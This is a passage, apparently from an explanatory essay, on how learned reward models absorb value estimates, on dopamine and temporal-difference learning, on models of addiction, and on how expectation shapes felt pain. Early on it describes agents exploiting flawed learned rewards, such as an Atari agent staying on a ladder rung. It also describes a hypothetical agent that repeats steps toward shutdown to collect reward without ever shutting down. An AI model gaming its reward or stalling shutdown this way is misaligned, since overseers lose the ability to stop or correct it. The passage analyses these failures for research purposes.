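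In the three-state example, the person would compare staying at the instrumental goal with moving to the terminal goal. The difference in value is only 1.19, because staying delays the large reward by one step. The person would choose to move about 77% of the time, and the reward model would put the terminal goal's reward 1.19 above the instrumental goal's, when the true difference is 21.

The third theorem combines these results. If the person's values are correct and the reward model learns from one-step comparisons, the best policy under the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal. With ε at 0.01, this holds for any M above about 1.01. The theorem covers only one-step comparisons, but Marklund and colleagues say the same failure follows with longer clips. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

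### How far does the result extend?

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems about bad policies only for the three-state example. They suggest that other tasks are at risk if the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding states are easy to revisit. They leave a general theorem to future work. They expect anticipated reward to influence real reward models, but not exactly as their formula describes.

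Marklund and colleagues' best real example comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in 2018. The agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and it stayed at the top rung. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving back and forth below a suspect's window. Marklund and colleagues attribute part of that behaviour to a different error, because the reward model also seemed to reward near misses.

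They also describe a hypothetical agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the reward model gives credit for steps towards shutdown, the agent can get more reward by repeating those steps than by shutting down. This incentive to keep running differs from the one in the usual argument about shutdown, which is that an agent needs to keep running to achieve its other goals.

The outcome also depends on how people judge clips. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. The reward model then learns the optimal advantage, which is the action's value minus the value of the best action in that state. Using this advantage as the reward is the same as applying potential-based shaping with the true values as potentials. The best action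 in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so the best policies stay the same. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal would earn −1.19 per step and moving on would earn 0.

If two clips start in the same state and the results of actions are certain, the two theories predict the same choices, because the advantage subtracts the same starting value from both scores and leaves their difference unchanged. Such comparisons can't show whether a person is judging the value reached or the progress made. A reward model that scores only the states reached will learn value either way, while one that scores actions can represent progress.

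Learned advantages also contain errors, which can add up when an agent repeats a loop. Suppose the best action in each state should have an advantage of 0 but the model gives it 0.05. An agent that drives in circles gains 0.05 per step for as long as it continues, while one that finishes the task stops receiving reward. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on the largest total reward available from a loop. They recommend skipping the reinforcement learning step and choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, so that the agent has no reward to accumulate.

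They also point out that chatbot training often treats each reply as a complete task, even when the people who compared the replies were judging part of a conversation. This effectively sets the discount factor to 0 between replies. A model trained this way can't collect the same reward again by prolonging the conversation, so the three-state failure shouldn't arise in that form. Training on long tasks with a reward at every step would bring the risk back.

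Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to learn r and V as separate functions and train the agent only on r. For example, a person may wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefer clips in which it moves left. The fitted V reflects this mistaken belief, while r still rewards only reaching the treasure. In simulations, the method recovered the reward function even when the person's beliefs were wrong.

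The proof assumes that people compare clips by imagining what would follow each one, and that they expect no clip to have a permanent effect. The second assumption fits irreversible mistakes poorly. The comparisons must also vary enough to separate the two functions. One-step clips from a shared starting state can't do this, because r cancels out of every choice.

### Are human preferences themselves value estimates?

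Separating r from V assumes that a person has a fixed reward function underneath their expectations. Some alignment researchers argue that most of what people call their preferences are learned value estimates. Babies have no interest in money, for example, but people learn to value it because it leads to food, comfort and approval, much as value moves back from C to A in the three-state chain. On this view, people learn to value friendship or freedom in the same way, and someone who says "I value freedom" is reporting a high value estimate for the idea of freedom.

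If this is right, training an AI system only on r could miss much of what people care about. Alice's r might contain little more than food, warmth and company, while her commitment to freedom would be part of V. Training on V would include that commitment but could also produce an agent that stays at the instrumental goal. It is also not obvious which goals should count as ends. Marklund and colleagues note that evolutionary biologists explain the desire to play as a means to survival and reproduction, yet people seem to want play for its own sake.

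One objection is that people can reject things their reward system would rate very highly. Heroin would produce a strong response in someone who has never taken it, but most people don't want to take it. Critics of the theory conclude that preferences also depend on learned habits and plans, which a value estimate alone doesn't capture. Its defenders reply that people who think about heroin also predict addiction and withdrawal, and refuse it because they give those outcomes a low value. This reply works best for deliberate choices, because a habit can continue without any new estimate of its value.

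Another objection is that some rewards may exist only to guide learning. A child's pleasure in a new skill may lead to more useful skills later, even if the adult would not endorse that pleasure as a goal. The theory also has little direct evidence where it matters most. The most precise recordings come from animals that predict food or drink a few seconds ahead, and applying those findings to a person's political ideals is a large step.

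The theory also has to explain why people don't reward themselves by imagining good outcomes. If thinking about freedom produced the same reward as having it, the estimate would produce the reward used to update it, like the bonus in the one-state loop. Defenders answer that imagined rewards are weaker than real ones and that real outcomes eventually correct them. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining dinner is still hungry in the evening. Hunger provides an external check, although expectations can change how rewarding the meal feels. Ideals such as freedom have no equally prompt check, so a mistaken estimate of their value could last much longer.

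## Does the brain train its predictions on its own predictions?

It probably does, to some extent. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to surprising rewards much like a TD error would. They also respond to cues that predict a reward, and when researchers silence them during such a cue, rats learn less about whatever came before it. Researchers still disagree about whether the signal is a TD error and how many steps back one prediction can train another.

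### What dopamine neurons respond to

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys matched the TD error. In a typical experiment, a light comes on and the monkey gets a drop of juice a moment later. At first the neurons fire a brief burst when the juice arrives. After training, they fire the burst when the light comes on and don't react to the juice. If the juice doesn't come, they pause at the moment it was due.

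The table shows the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), for each event, where s is the situation just before the event and s′ is the situation just after it. The juice is worth 1, and γ is 1 to keep the numbers simple.

| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
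| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Pause |

No reward arrives with the light, so the whole error at that moment comes from a rise in the monkey's own estimate of future reward. A TD learner would use this error to train its estimates for earlier states.

*Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that about 75% to 80% of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food or drink. They respond with a burst that starts within a tenth of a second and can triple their firing rate. The neurons normally fire only three to five times per second, which leaves little room for a decrease, so larger negative errors produce longer pauses instead. The match with TD goes beyond single rewards. When monkeys worked through a task with several steps, the responses followed the difference between the discounted sum of all the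 coming rewards and the current prediction of that sum.

These recordings don't show that the signal causes learning. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes blocking, the effect used in the standard test. An animal first learns that cue A predicts food. The experimenter then presents A with a new cue, X, and gives the same food. Because A already predicts the food, there is no prediction error, and the animal learns little about X. In monkeys, the dopamine neurons later responded to a control cue but not to the blocked one.

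Rats did learn about X when researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons as the food arrived, creating an error where there would have been none. In another experiment, researchers briefly silenced the neurons while rats received exactly the food they expected. The rats then responded less to the cues, as if the food had disappointed them.

Both manipulations changed the error at the time of the reward. That error depends partly on the food itself, which is independent of the brain's predictions, at least if expecting the food doesn't change how good it tastes. Bootstrapping, however, depends on the error at the cue.

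### Can one prediction train another?

The behavioural sign of bootstrapping is second-order conditioning. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then plays a tone before the light and gives no food. The animal starts to respond to the tone as if food were coming, although food has never followed it.

A TD learner updates the tone's value estimate toward the light's. Suppose the light starts at 1 and the tone at 0, with a step size of 0.2 and no discounting. The tone's estimate is 0.2 after one trial and 0.41 after four. It then falls to 0.06 by trial 20, because the light is no longer followed by food and is losing its own value. The animal's estimates can therefore pass value from the light back to the tone without any reward, but the effect is temporary.

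Second-order conditioning could also arise in other ways, for instance if the animal linked the tone directly to its habitual response to the light. Researchers therefore tested whether the dopamine burst at the light was necessary. They gave 16 rats a light-sensitive protein that let a laser silence their dopamine neurons, and taught them that a visual cue predicted sugar pellets. They then played one of two new sounds before the visual cue, without giving pellets. For one sound, the laser silenced the neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of the visual cue. For the other, it silenced them two to three minutes after the trial.

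When the rats later heard each sound alone, they spent less time at the food port after the first sound than after the second. Control rats without the protein responded strongly to both.

By itself, this result has two possible explanations. The burst might be an error that trains the response to the sound. Or it might carry the prediction of pellets, in which case silencing it would remove the prediction and leave nothing to cause an error.

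The researchers separated these explanations with a blocking test in the same rats. They presented the trained visual cue with a new sound, silenced the neurons at the start of the visual cue, and then delivered pellets. If the burst carried the prediction, silencing it would have made the pellets surprising, and the rats would have learned about the new sound. Instead, the visual cue blocked learning about the sound as well as it did without silencing. The rats could apparently still predict the pellets, but could not use the start of that prediction to learn about an earlier sound.

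The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The main difference between the sounds had a one-sided p-value of 0.03, and ten rats in a second laboratory showed the same effect. The blocking test relies on finding no difference, which is hard to establish with 16 animals. The laser was off in the final tests, which matters because silencing at that point could have reduced responding without any difference in learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, a 2026 modelling paper, argues that dopamine released at a cue can increase an animal's response directly.

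The experiment also does not show what the animal learns. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, a review, notes that several studies have challenged the idea that the signal passes back an amount of value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about sequences of events. The rats associated the earlier cues with the particular events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues did not gain value of their own. One prediction may therefore train another without the brain passing back the single number for value that the TD equation passes back.

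### A loop between the striatum and dopamine neurons

For estimates to train each other, dopamine has to change the neurons that hold the estimates, and those neurons have to influence later dopamine release. Both most likely happen in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the front of the brain that receives much of the dopamine and sends signals back to the cells that release it.

In *Phasic dopamine reinforces distinct striatal stimulus encoding in the olfactory tubercle*, Oettl, Scheller and colleagues (2020) studied a part of the ventral striatum that receives information about smells. They exposed mice to two flower odours and followed one with a short artificial burst of dopamine. The mice never received a reward. Neurons excited by the paired odour responded to it more strongly for at least 20 minutes afterwards, and the mice sniffed more when they smelled it. The response to the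 other odour didn't change.

In a second experiment, mice learned which of two odours came with a reward, and then the odours swapped roles. The response to the rewarded odour grew in the same way. Oettl and colleagues looked for striatal and dopamine neurons that repeatedly fired in sequence. In 63 closely timed pairs, the striatal neuron tended to fire first, while 296 pairs of other cell types showed no such order. They concluded that the two regions form a reinforcing loop, in which dopamine strengthens the striatal response, which then drives dopamine. But firing first doesn't prove that one neuron drives the other, since both could respond to a third area at different speeds.

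Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, tested how striatal neurons affect dopamine by stimulating them in mice that had learned no task. They focused on D1 neurons, one of the two main types in the striatum. Dopamine rose briefly when the stimulation started and dipped when it stopped. When the stimulation increased slowly, dopamine rose a little, then dipped a lot at the end. The D1 neurons' activity followed the stimulation, so the circuit between them and the dopamine neurons must have computed the change in that activity.

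Dopamine also stayed below its normal level while the stimulation was constant. A TD error does the same when the estimate stays constant and no reward comes. With V at 10 and γ at 0.9, the error is 9 − 10 = −1 at every step. This small negative error helps keep the loop stable because it gradually removes an expectation that no reward supports. A circuit that reported only changes in the estimate would have a loop gain of 1, and any constant estimate would produce no error. Campbell and colleagues found that a discount factor below 1 fitted their data better than change alone. They estimated it at 0.53 per second, which makes a reward two seconds away count for 0.28 of an immediate one. Two earlier estimates from mice were 0.56 and about 0.9, so the number is still uncertain.

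They also paired an odour with artificial dopamine instead of water. The D1 neurons gradually responded more to the odour. The dopamine neurons developed a burst at the odour and a dip when the stimulation was omitted, but both were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. When the researchers drugged this part of the striatum in mice that worked for real water, the dopamine neurons responded less to the predictive odour and much more to the water, as they would if the mice had partly lost the prediction.

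Dopamine strengthens the signals that drive dopamine, but subtracting the existing prediction normally keeps this loop from growing without limit, as Schultz (2024) explains in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*. Each error updates the prediction, which changes the next error. If the reward stays the same, the errors shrink towards zero, as they did at C in the three-state chain. Once the animal fully expects a reward of 10, it needs one of about 20 to get a dopamine burst as large as the first. Schultz argues that this draws animals towards ever better rewards and may also cause restlessness and greed.

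This recursion alone isn't bootstrapping. With one cue and one reward, the prediction affects the error, but the target is still the reward, so the loop gain is 0.

### Could the brain manage without chains of predictions?

A cue can come to trigger a dopamine burst without the brain training one estimate on another. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) proposed in *PVLV* that the brain uses two separate systems. The primary value system learns to expect a reward at the moment it arrives and cancels the burst the reward would otherwise trigger. The learned value system associates cues with rewards and produces the burst at the cue.

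Both systems learn from the reward itself. For the learned value system, the update is

change in the cue's value = step size × (reward received − cue's value)

This update applies only when a reward is present or the primary system expects one. Otherwise, each time a cue began, the system would learn that there was no reward, and the cue's value would disappear. The target contains no value estimate, so the loop gain is 0, but the brain's expectations still affect when the system learns. If an expected reward doesn't come, the target is 0 and the cue loses value.

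O'Reilly and colleagues designed the model partly because a chain of TD predictions is only as reliable as its least reliable step. A dog learns that the jingle of a leash means a walk, even though the owner may check email or turn off the television first. In TD with one-step targets, value has to travel back through these intervening events, which differ from day to day. The few experiments on the question found that animals learn just as well when the delay between cue and reward varies.

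The model also predicts that conditioning should be weak or absent beyond the second order, and the only two references O'Reilly and colleagues found were consistent with this. But they are weaker evidence against TD than they appear, because a TD learner would also show only a weak effect, which a small experiment could miss. In the earlier example, the tone's estimate peaked at 0.41 of the light's. If the experimenter then put a buzzer before the tone, and left out both the light and the food, the buzzer's estimate would peak at 0.41 × 0.41, or 0.17, of the light's.

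The dopamine recordings are a more serious problem for simple versions of TD, in which the burst moves back from the reward to the cue. The response to the reward should therefore shrink as the response to the cue grows. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, list findings that don't fit. When the reward comes more than about four seconds after the cue, the neurons learn to respond to the cue but still respond almost fully to the reward, even after long training. If a reward comes early, they fire a burst but don't pause at the usual time, although a simple TD model still predicts a reward then. Mollick and colleagues explain the missing pause by proposing that the brain stops expecting a reward once it has arrived.

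PVLV also has problems accounting for timing. *Timing and expectation of reward*, which presents a rival model, points out that PVLV relies on a signal that builds up from the cue to the reward but doesn't explain how that signal adjusts to different delays. O'Reilly and colleagues saw no strong evidence in 2007 of a burst moving gradually backwards in time, but Schultz reports that small signals of this kind have since appeared in some learning tasks.

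The experiment that silenced dopamine at a cue shows that at least one learned prediction can help train another through dopamine. It is less certain whether the brain repeats this over many steps, as TD does. The experiment also doesn't rule out PVLV, which assigns second-order conditioning to a separate part of the amygdala.

### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more radical alternative, a model called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). In this model, when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal works out which events tend to come before it more often than chance would explain. It can then use this to predict how likely the reward is to follow each of those events.

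Suppose a mouse experiences 100 cues and 50 rewards, and 40 of the rewards follow a cue. Looking back from the rewards, the mouse finds that a cue came before 80% of them. Multiplying this by the number of rewards per cue gives 0.8 × 50/100 = 0.4, the chance that a cue leads to a reward. The mouse gets this prediction by counting, without using its estimate for the next moment as a target. In ANCCR, dopamine signals the strength of such causal links. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests meant to separate the two theories, and reported that ANCCR explained the results in every animal while the TD account did not.

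Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, challenged this with a test in which extra rewards either did or did not have a cue of their own. Mice first learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time. They got no water at any other time. The researchers then split the mice into groups:

- One group also got water without warning, as often as it got water after A.
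- A second group got the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.
- A third group continued as before.

In both groups that got extra water, the share of rewards that followed A fell from all to half, so a simple backward-looking rule predicts the same result in each. But only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after smelling A. Their dopamine response to A also fell clearly, while in the mice that smelled C it fell only a little.

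TD can explain the difference because the error at A is the value of having smelled A minus the value of waiting. If waiting is worth 0.1 and A is worth 0.7, the error is 0.6. Unannounced water might raise the value of waiting to 0.3, which would reduce the error to 0.4. When C announces the extra water, the mouse can credit that water to C rather than to waiting.

This explanation depends heavily on how the model divides up the time between trials. Qian and colleagues show that a TD model with no states for that time predicts no change in either group, while one that tracks time perfectly throughout the session predicts a fall in both. They needed a model in between. That flexibility makes TD harder to refute, although they also found that neural networks trained with TD errors developed states much like those of their best hand-built model.

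*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a January 2026 reply from supporters of ANCCR, argues that Qian and colleagues overlooked generalisation between cues. Animals often come to treat two cues as alike if both lead to the same reward. In the group that smelled C, an odour still came before every reward, so the mice could keep a general link between odours and water that protected their response to A. Unannounced water weakens this general link as well as the specific link between A and water.

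Both theories can now explain the result, each with an added assumption about how mice represent their situation. Giving a different but equally valuable reward after C might help distinguish them. This should weaken the generalisation that ANCCR relies on, but have little effect in a TD model that tracks only value.

Recordings of dopamine that climbs as a reward approaches haven't settled the question either. An error that an animal can predict should disappear, so these ramps look odd for a TD signal. However, Campbell and colleagues note that the value estimate may rise faster and faster near the reward, which would produce a growing error. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found ramps in mice only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials, a pattern that any successful theory will have to explain.

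### Where do the brain's states come from?

A TD learner needs to know which state it is in, and an animal has to learn this too. A mouse waiting for water, for example, has to keep track of how long ago it smelled the odour. When the situation is ambiguous, dopamine neurons seem to compute their errors from the probabilities of the possible states, as Starkweather and Uchida describe in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*.

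The same error signal could train both the states and their values. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* simulates this idea with a small network that represents the cortex and keeps a changing record of recent events. The network's connections to a value unit represent those from the cortex to the striatum. After each half-second step, one TD error changes both these connections and the ones within the network.

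The usual method for training such a network adjusts each cortical connection using the strengths of the later connections in the striatum, but a cortical neuron has no known way to detect those strengths. The simulation uses fixed random numbers in their place when it adjusts the cortical connections. During training, the striatal connections gradually aligned with the random numbers, so the feedback pushed the cortical connections in roughly the right direction.

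The networks had to predict a reward that came 1.5 seconds after a cue, with gaps of varying length between trials. The network with random feedback estimated the values better than a network whose internal connections never changed. With seven units, it succeeded less often than the standard method, but with 25 or more it did slightly better. Restricting the connections and the feedback to non-negative values didn't worsen performance and may have improved it, because the two were then partly aligned from the start.

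If the brain works this way, an estimate is not only part of its own training target but also reshapes the features that determine how much learning about one moment changes the estimate for another. The loop gain could then change as the animal learns, as it does in the deep networks that Yue and colleagues studied. The simulation shows that such learning is possible in simple tasks, but not that real cortex does it, and the simulation's errors grew as the delay before the reward increased.

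### A drug that prediction cannot cancel

Addictive drugs might break the loop by keeping the error from reaching zero. Cocaine, for example, raises dopamine by acting directly on the brain's chemistry, whether or not the user expected it. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) presents a TD model in which learning can never cancel this extra dopamine.

For an ordinary reward, the model's error is

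δ = γᵈ[R(s′) + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here d is the delay before the next state. As *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* explains, learning stops when the estimate matches the reward, because δ is then 0. For a drug, Redish added a positive term D, the dopamine that the drug produces directly:

δ = max{γᵈ[R(s′) + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

The maximum prevents the error from ever falling below D, however high the estimate V(s) already is.

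In this example, food and a drug each give a natural reward of 1, the drug's D is 0.5, and each trial ends with the reward. Estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and there is no delay. The middle column shows what would happen if the estimate could cancel the drug's extra dopamine as it cancels ordinary reward.

| Trials | Food | Drug, if prediction can cancel D | Drug in Redish's model |
|---|---|---|---|
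| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

At first the two drug columns are the same. Once the estimate passes 1, the error in Redish's model stays at 0.5, so every dose adds another 0.05 to the estimate. The target is then always 0.5 above the current estimate, so the loop gain is exactly 1 and the estimate rises without limit. From the 91st dose onwards, the drug's estimated value is higher than that of an alternative worth 5, such as keeping a job.

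This would explain why some people keep choosing a drug as its costs rise. The model also fits recordings from animals that gave themselves cocaine. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, reports that their dopamine rose both at the cue and when they received the drug, whereas the dopamine response to a natural reward fades once the reward is expected.

### Does cocaine prevent blocking?

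Redish's model predicts that blocking should never occur with cocaine, which researchers can test. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone means cocaine, and then gets cocaine after the tone and a light together. With food, the tone would already predict the reward, so the rat would have no error to learn from and wouldn't learn about the light. In the model, an error of at least D remains after every dose of cocaine, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

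Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found that earlier training with one cocaine cue reduced what rats learned about another, an effect called blocking. This contradicts the claim that cocaine always produces a signal of better-than-expected reward strong enough to teach the rats about any cue present. Partial blocking could still occur if prediction cancelled most but not all of the drug's effect.

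*Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010) tested another consequence of Redish's model. Rats learned to press two levers for large doses of cocaine, and the researchers then cut the dose on one of them. In the model, even a small dose has a positive D, so the value of that lever should keep rising. Instead, the rats' preference for it fell. They had apparently learned from a negative error, as they would have with food.

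These results are stronger evidence against the maximum in the equation than against the idea that drugs raise the error. If D is simply added, as in the middle column of the table, the estimate settles at 1.5. The expected drug then causes no error, so blocking occurs, and a smaller dose lowers the estimate. Campbell and colleagues' results in mice also favour simple addition, since artificial dopamine stimulation produced a smaller response when an odour had led the mice to expect it. But that stimulation was brief and local, whereas a drug acts for minutes across the whole brain.

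The review *Disordered gambling* reports that tests in people have given mixed results. It also raises the broader objection that the model gives drugs a unique power to cause addiction, although people can become addicted to gambling without taking a drug. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, himself describes the definition of addiction as elusive, and a single faulty term in one equation may not cover every case.

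Later models explain compulsive drug use without values that grow without limit. Some assume that long use raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal, which offsets the drug's effect. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) instead divides decisions into levels, from abstract plans down to detailed movements. Each level learns partly from the one above, and the drug adds a fixed amount at every step down. If that amount is 2, and a severe punishment makes the drug's value −5 at the top of four levels, its values from top to bottom are −5, −3, −1 and 1. Even after all these values have stopped changing, a person could judge that the drug isn't worth taking and still reach for it out of habit.

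## Can an expectation change the experience that is supposed to test it?

People report more pain from the same heat when they expect more, so the expectation partly shapes the evidence that should correct it. This effect is too weak to sustain a false belief on its own, but the belief can last if people also learn less from experiences that contradict it.

In the dopamine experiments, researchers had to assume that expecting food does not change its taste. Such assumptions are easier to test in people, because they can rate both what they expect and what they feel.

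### How much of felt pain comes from expecting it?

*Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes an experiment, led by Marieke Jepma and published in 2018, in which participants first saw geometric shapes paired with drawings of thermometers that showed a high or low temperature. They then saw the same shapes before receiving painful heat, but the shapes no longer predicted how hot it would be. People still reported less pain after the "low" shapes. Their bodily responses to the heat and activity in a brain pattern that tracks pain were also weaker.

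In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain, vicarious pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) dropped the training stage. They applied heat of 48, 49 or 50 °C to volunteers' forearms. Before each stimulus, the volunteer saw ten dots on a scale, supposedly the ratings of ten earlier participants. The dots were actually random, with either a high or a low average that was unrelated to the heat. The volunteers rated the pain they expected, felt the heat, and then rated the pain they had felt. In two similar tasks, they watched videos of people in pain or mentally rotated objects. The researchers recruited 111 people, who did up to 72 trials of each task over three days.

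High dots raised the ratings in all three tasks, whatever the strength of the stimulus. The model that the researchers fitted appears in an earlier report on the project, *Confirmation Bias Is Generalizable Across Pain, Negative Emotion, and Cognitive Effort* (2024):

felt pain = (1 − w) × stimulus + w × expected pain

The stimulus here is the average pain that heat of that strength causes. The person then moves the expectation partway towards the felt pain, so felt pain is the training target. The loop gain, w, averaged 0.21 for pain (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.24), 0.16 for other people's pain and 0.22 for mental effort.

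Suppose someone expects a pain of 70 and the heat is worth 50. The felt pain is 0.79 × 50 + 0.21 × 70 = 54.2, so the error is −15.8 instead of −20, about a fifth smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, each trial removes 7.9% of the gap instead of 10%, and the gap takes about eight trials to halve instead of six or seven. The expectation still ends up at 50. Tor Wager, the senior author of both studies, called the 2018 result a positive feedback loop in an article published by the AAU, an association of American universities. The feedback is positive, but a gain of 0.21 is small enough that the errors still shrink.

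### Why a false expectation can last anyway

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also found a confirmation bias in how people learned. After high dots, people adjusted their expectations more when the heat hurt more than expected than when it hurt less. After low dots, they adjusted more when it hurt less than expected. This bias appeared in all three tasks, and the best-fitting model included it.

The following example uses invented learning rates, 0.4 for errors that agree with the dots and 0.1 for errors that don't. The heat is equally likely to be worth 40, 50 or 60, so the correct expectation is 50. The table shows what happens to someone who has seen high dots and expects 55.

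| Stimulus | Felt pain | Error | Learning rate | Change in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58.95 | +3.95 | 0.4 | +1.580 |
| 50 | 51.05 | −3.95 | 0.1 | −0.395 |
| 40 | 43.15 | −11.85 | 0.1 | −1.185 |

Two trials in three are milder than the person expects, but the changes to the expectation add up to zero, so it stays around 55 however long the experiment goes on. An expectation that started at 52 would rise to 55, so the effect of a meaningless cue can grow. By the same arithmetic, the expectation after low dots settles at about 45.

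The value of w doesn't affect where these expectations settle, because it scales every error by the same factor, 0.79. It does determine how much the false expectation changes the pain the person feels. Heat that would otherwise feel like 50 feels like 51.05 after high dots and 48.95 after low dots. If w were 0, the person would still expect different amounts of pain after high and low dots but would feel the same amount.

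The example also depends on the heat varying. If it were always worth 50, every trial would fall below an expectation of 55, and the expectation would eventually drop to 50 even at the slow learning rate. In HealthDay's *Other People’s Opinions Can Shape How You Feel About Pain, Mental Challenges*, Yazdanpanah describes a person whose back has healed but who still expects bending to hurt, and so feels some pain when bending. On this model, the person would slowly learn that bending is safe if the back never hurt by itself, but might not if it still had occasional bad days.

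### How strong is the evidence on pain?

The effect of the dots shrank modestly over the 72 trials and was still substantial at the end. That fits the example, but it would also fit a slow decline towards zero, and each person saw only about 36 trials with each kind of dots. The effect might also have lasted because each trial had a new set of dots that supposedly showed ratings of that particular stimulus, which gave a trusting volunteer some reason to take each set seriously. Some volunteers, mainly in the other two tasks, were best described by a model in which they followed the dots and learned nothing.

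The reported effect sizes for the dots ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, almost as high as the 0.78 to 0.86 for the stimulus itself. But the fitted weight on expectation is only about a fifth, so these figures seem to measure how consistently people's ratings shifted rather than how far.

It is harder to tell whether expectation changes the pain or only the rating. If people learned from the raw sensation and adjusted only what they wrote down, the loop gain would be zero. Yazdanpanah and colleagues found that the pain rating on one trial predicted the next expectation after they controlled for the cues and earlier ratings, which suggests that the altered experience feeds back into later expectations. However, Botvinik-Nezer, Geuter and colleagues (2025) showed 45 people similar invented ratings and conclude in *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain* that such cues mainly influence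 higher-level processes in the brain rather than early perception. Both findings can be true if people learn from their considered judgement of the pain.

People can create the expectation themselves. In *Pain modulation by self-generated expectations* (Mourkojannis, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), 42 people deliberately raised their expectation of pain, lowered it or left it alone, and their pain ratings differed across the three conditions.

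### Learning more from results that support a choice

The same imbalance appears when people choose between options and see the results. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, ran two experiments with 20 people each. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, each of which won or lost a point with some probability. In one experiment, they saw only the result of their choice and learned more from results that were better than expected, which could have been simple optimism. In the other, they also saw the result for the symbol they rejected, and for that symbol they learned more from results that were *worse* than expected. They therefore gave extra weight to results that supported their choice.

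Suppose results that support a learner's choice count three times as much as results that oppose it. A symbol that wins a point half the time and loses one otherwise is worth 0 on average, but a learner that keeps choosing it will come to value it at +0.5, and one that keeps rejecting it will come to value it at −0.5. The feedback passes through the choice, which determines how much each error counts, while the target is still the actual payoff.

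With one symbol that wins 60% of the time and another that wins 40%, a learner that always picks the symbol it rates higher can end up in either of two states:

| | 60% symbol | 40% symbol |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Learner is choosing the 60% symbol | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Learner is choosing the 40% symbol | −0.33 | 0.33 |

In the bottom row, the learner sees both results every time and still prefers the worse symbol. Unlike the hot stove effect, this error doesn't depend on missing data. The wrong preference can sustain itself if the ratio of the two learning rates is greater than the better symbol's odds of winning. The ratio has to be above 1.5 for symbols that win 60% and 40% of the time, and above 3 for 75% and 25%.

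Real people's ratios may be large enough to sustain a wrong preference. Palminteri and colleagues split the participants who saw both results into a less biased and a more biased half, and their averages imply ratios of roughly 2 and 6. In one condition, a symbol won 83% of the time and its partner 17%, and the two swapped after 12 trials. The threshold for this condition is about 4.9, so only the more biased half should be able to get stuck preferring the symbol that used to win more often. That half did choose worse after the swap, but the 12 remaining trials were too few to distinguish a permanently wrong preference from a slow correction. When the odds stayed the same, both halves did equally well, perhaps because early results usually favoured the better symbol.

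### When the bias pays

Confirmation bias can raise earnings when choices are noisy. In the table, a biased learner that has found the better symbol estimates the gap between the two at 1.27, although the true gap is 0.4. The wider gap makes it less likely to pick the worse symbol by chance. If the chance of picking a symbol is the logistic function of three times its estimated lead over the other, an unbiased learner picks the better symbol 77% of the time and earns 0.11 points per trial. The biased one picks it about 98% of the time and earns 0.19. With this much randomness, the biased learner also doesn't stay in the bad state in the bottom row, because it tries the other symbol often enough to escape.

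*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* cites a decade of research suggesting that confirmation bias can improve individuals' decisions, and its own simulations extend this finding to groups. The value estimates are still wrong, though, and a person who used them to decide how much to pay for a turn would pay too much.

### Is it only a habit of repeating choices?

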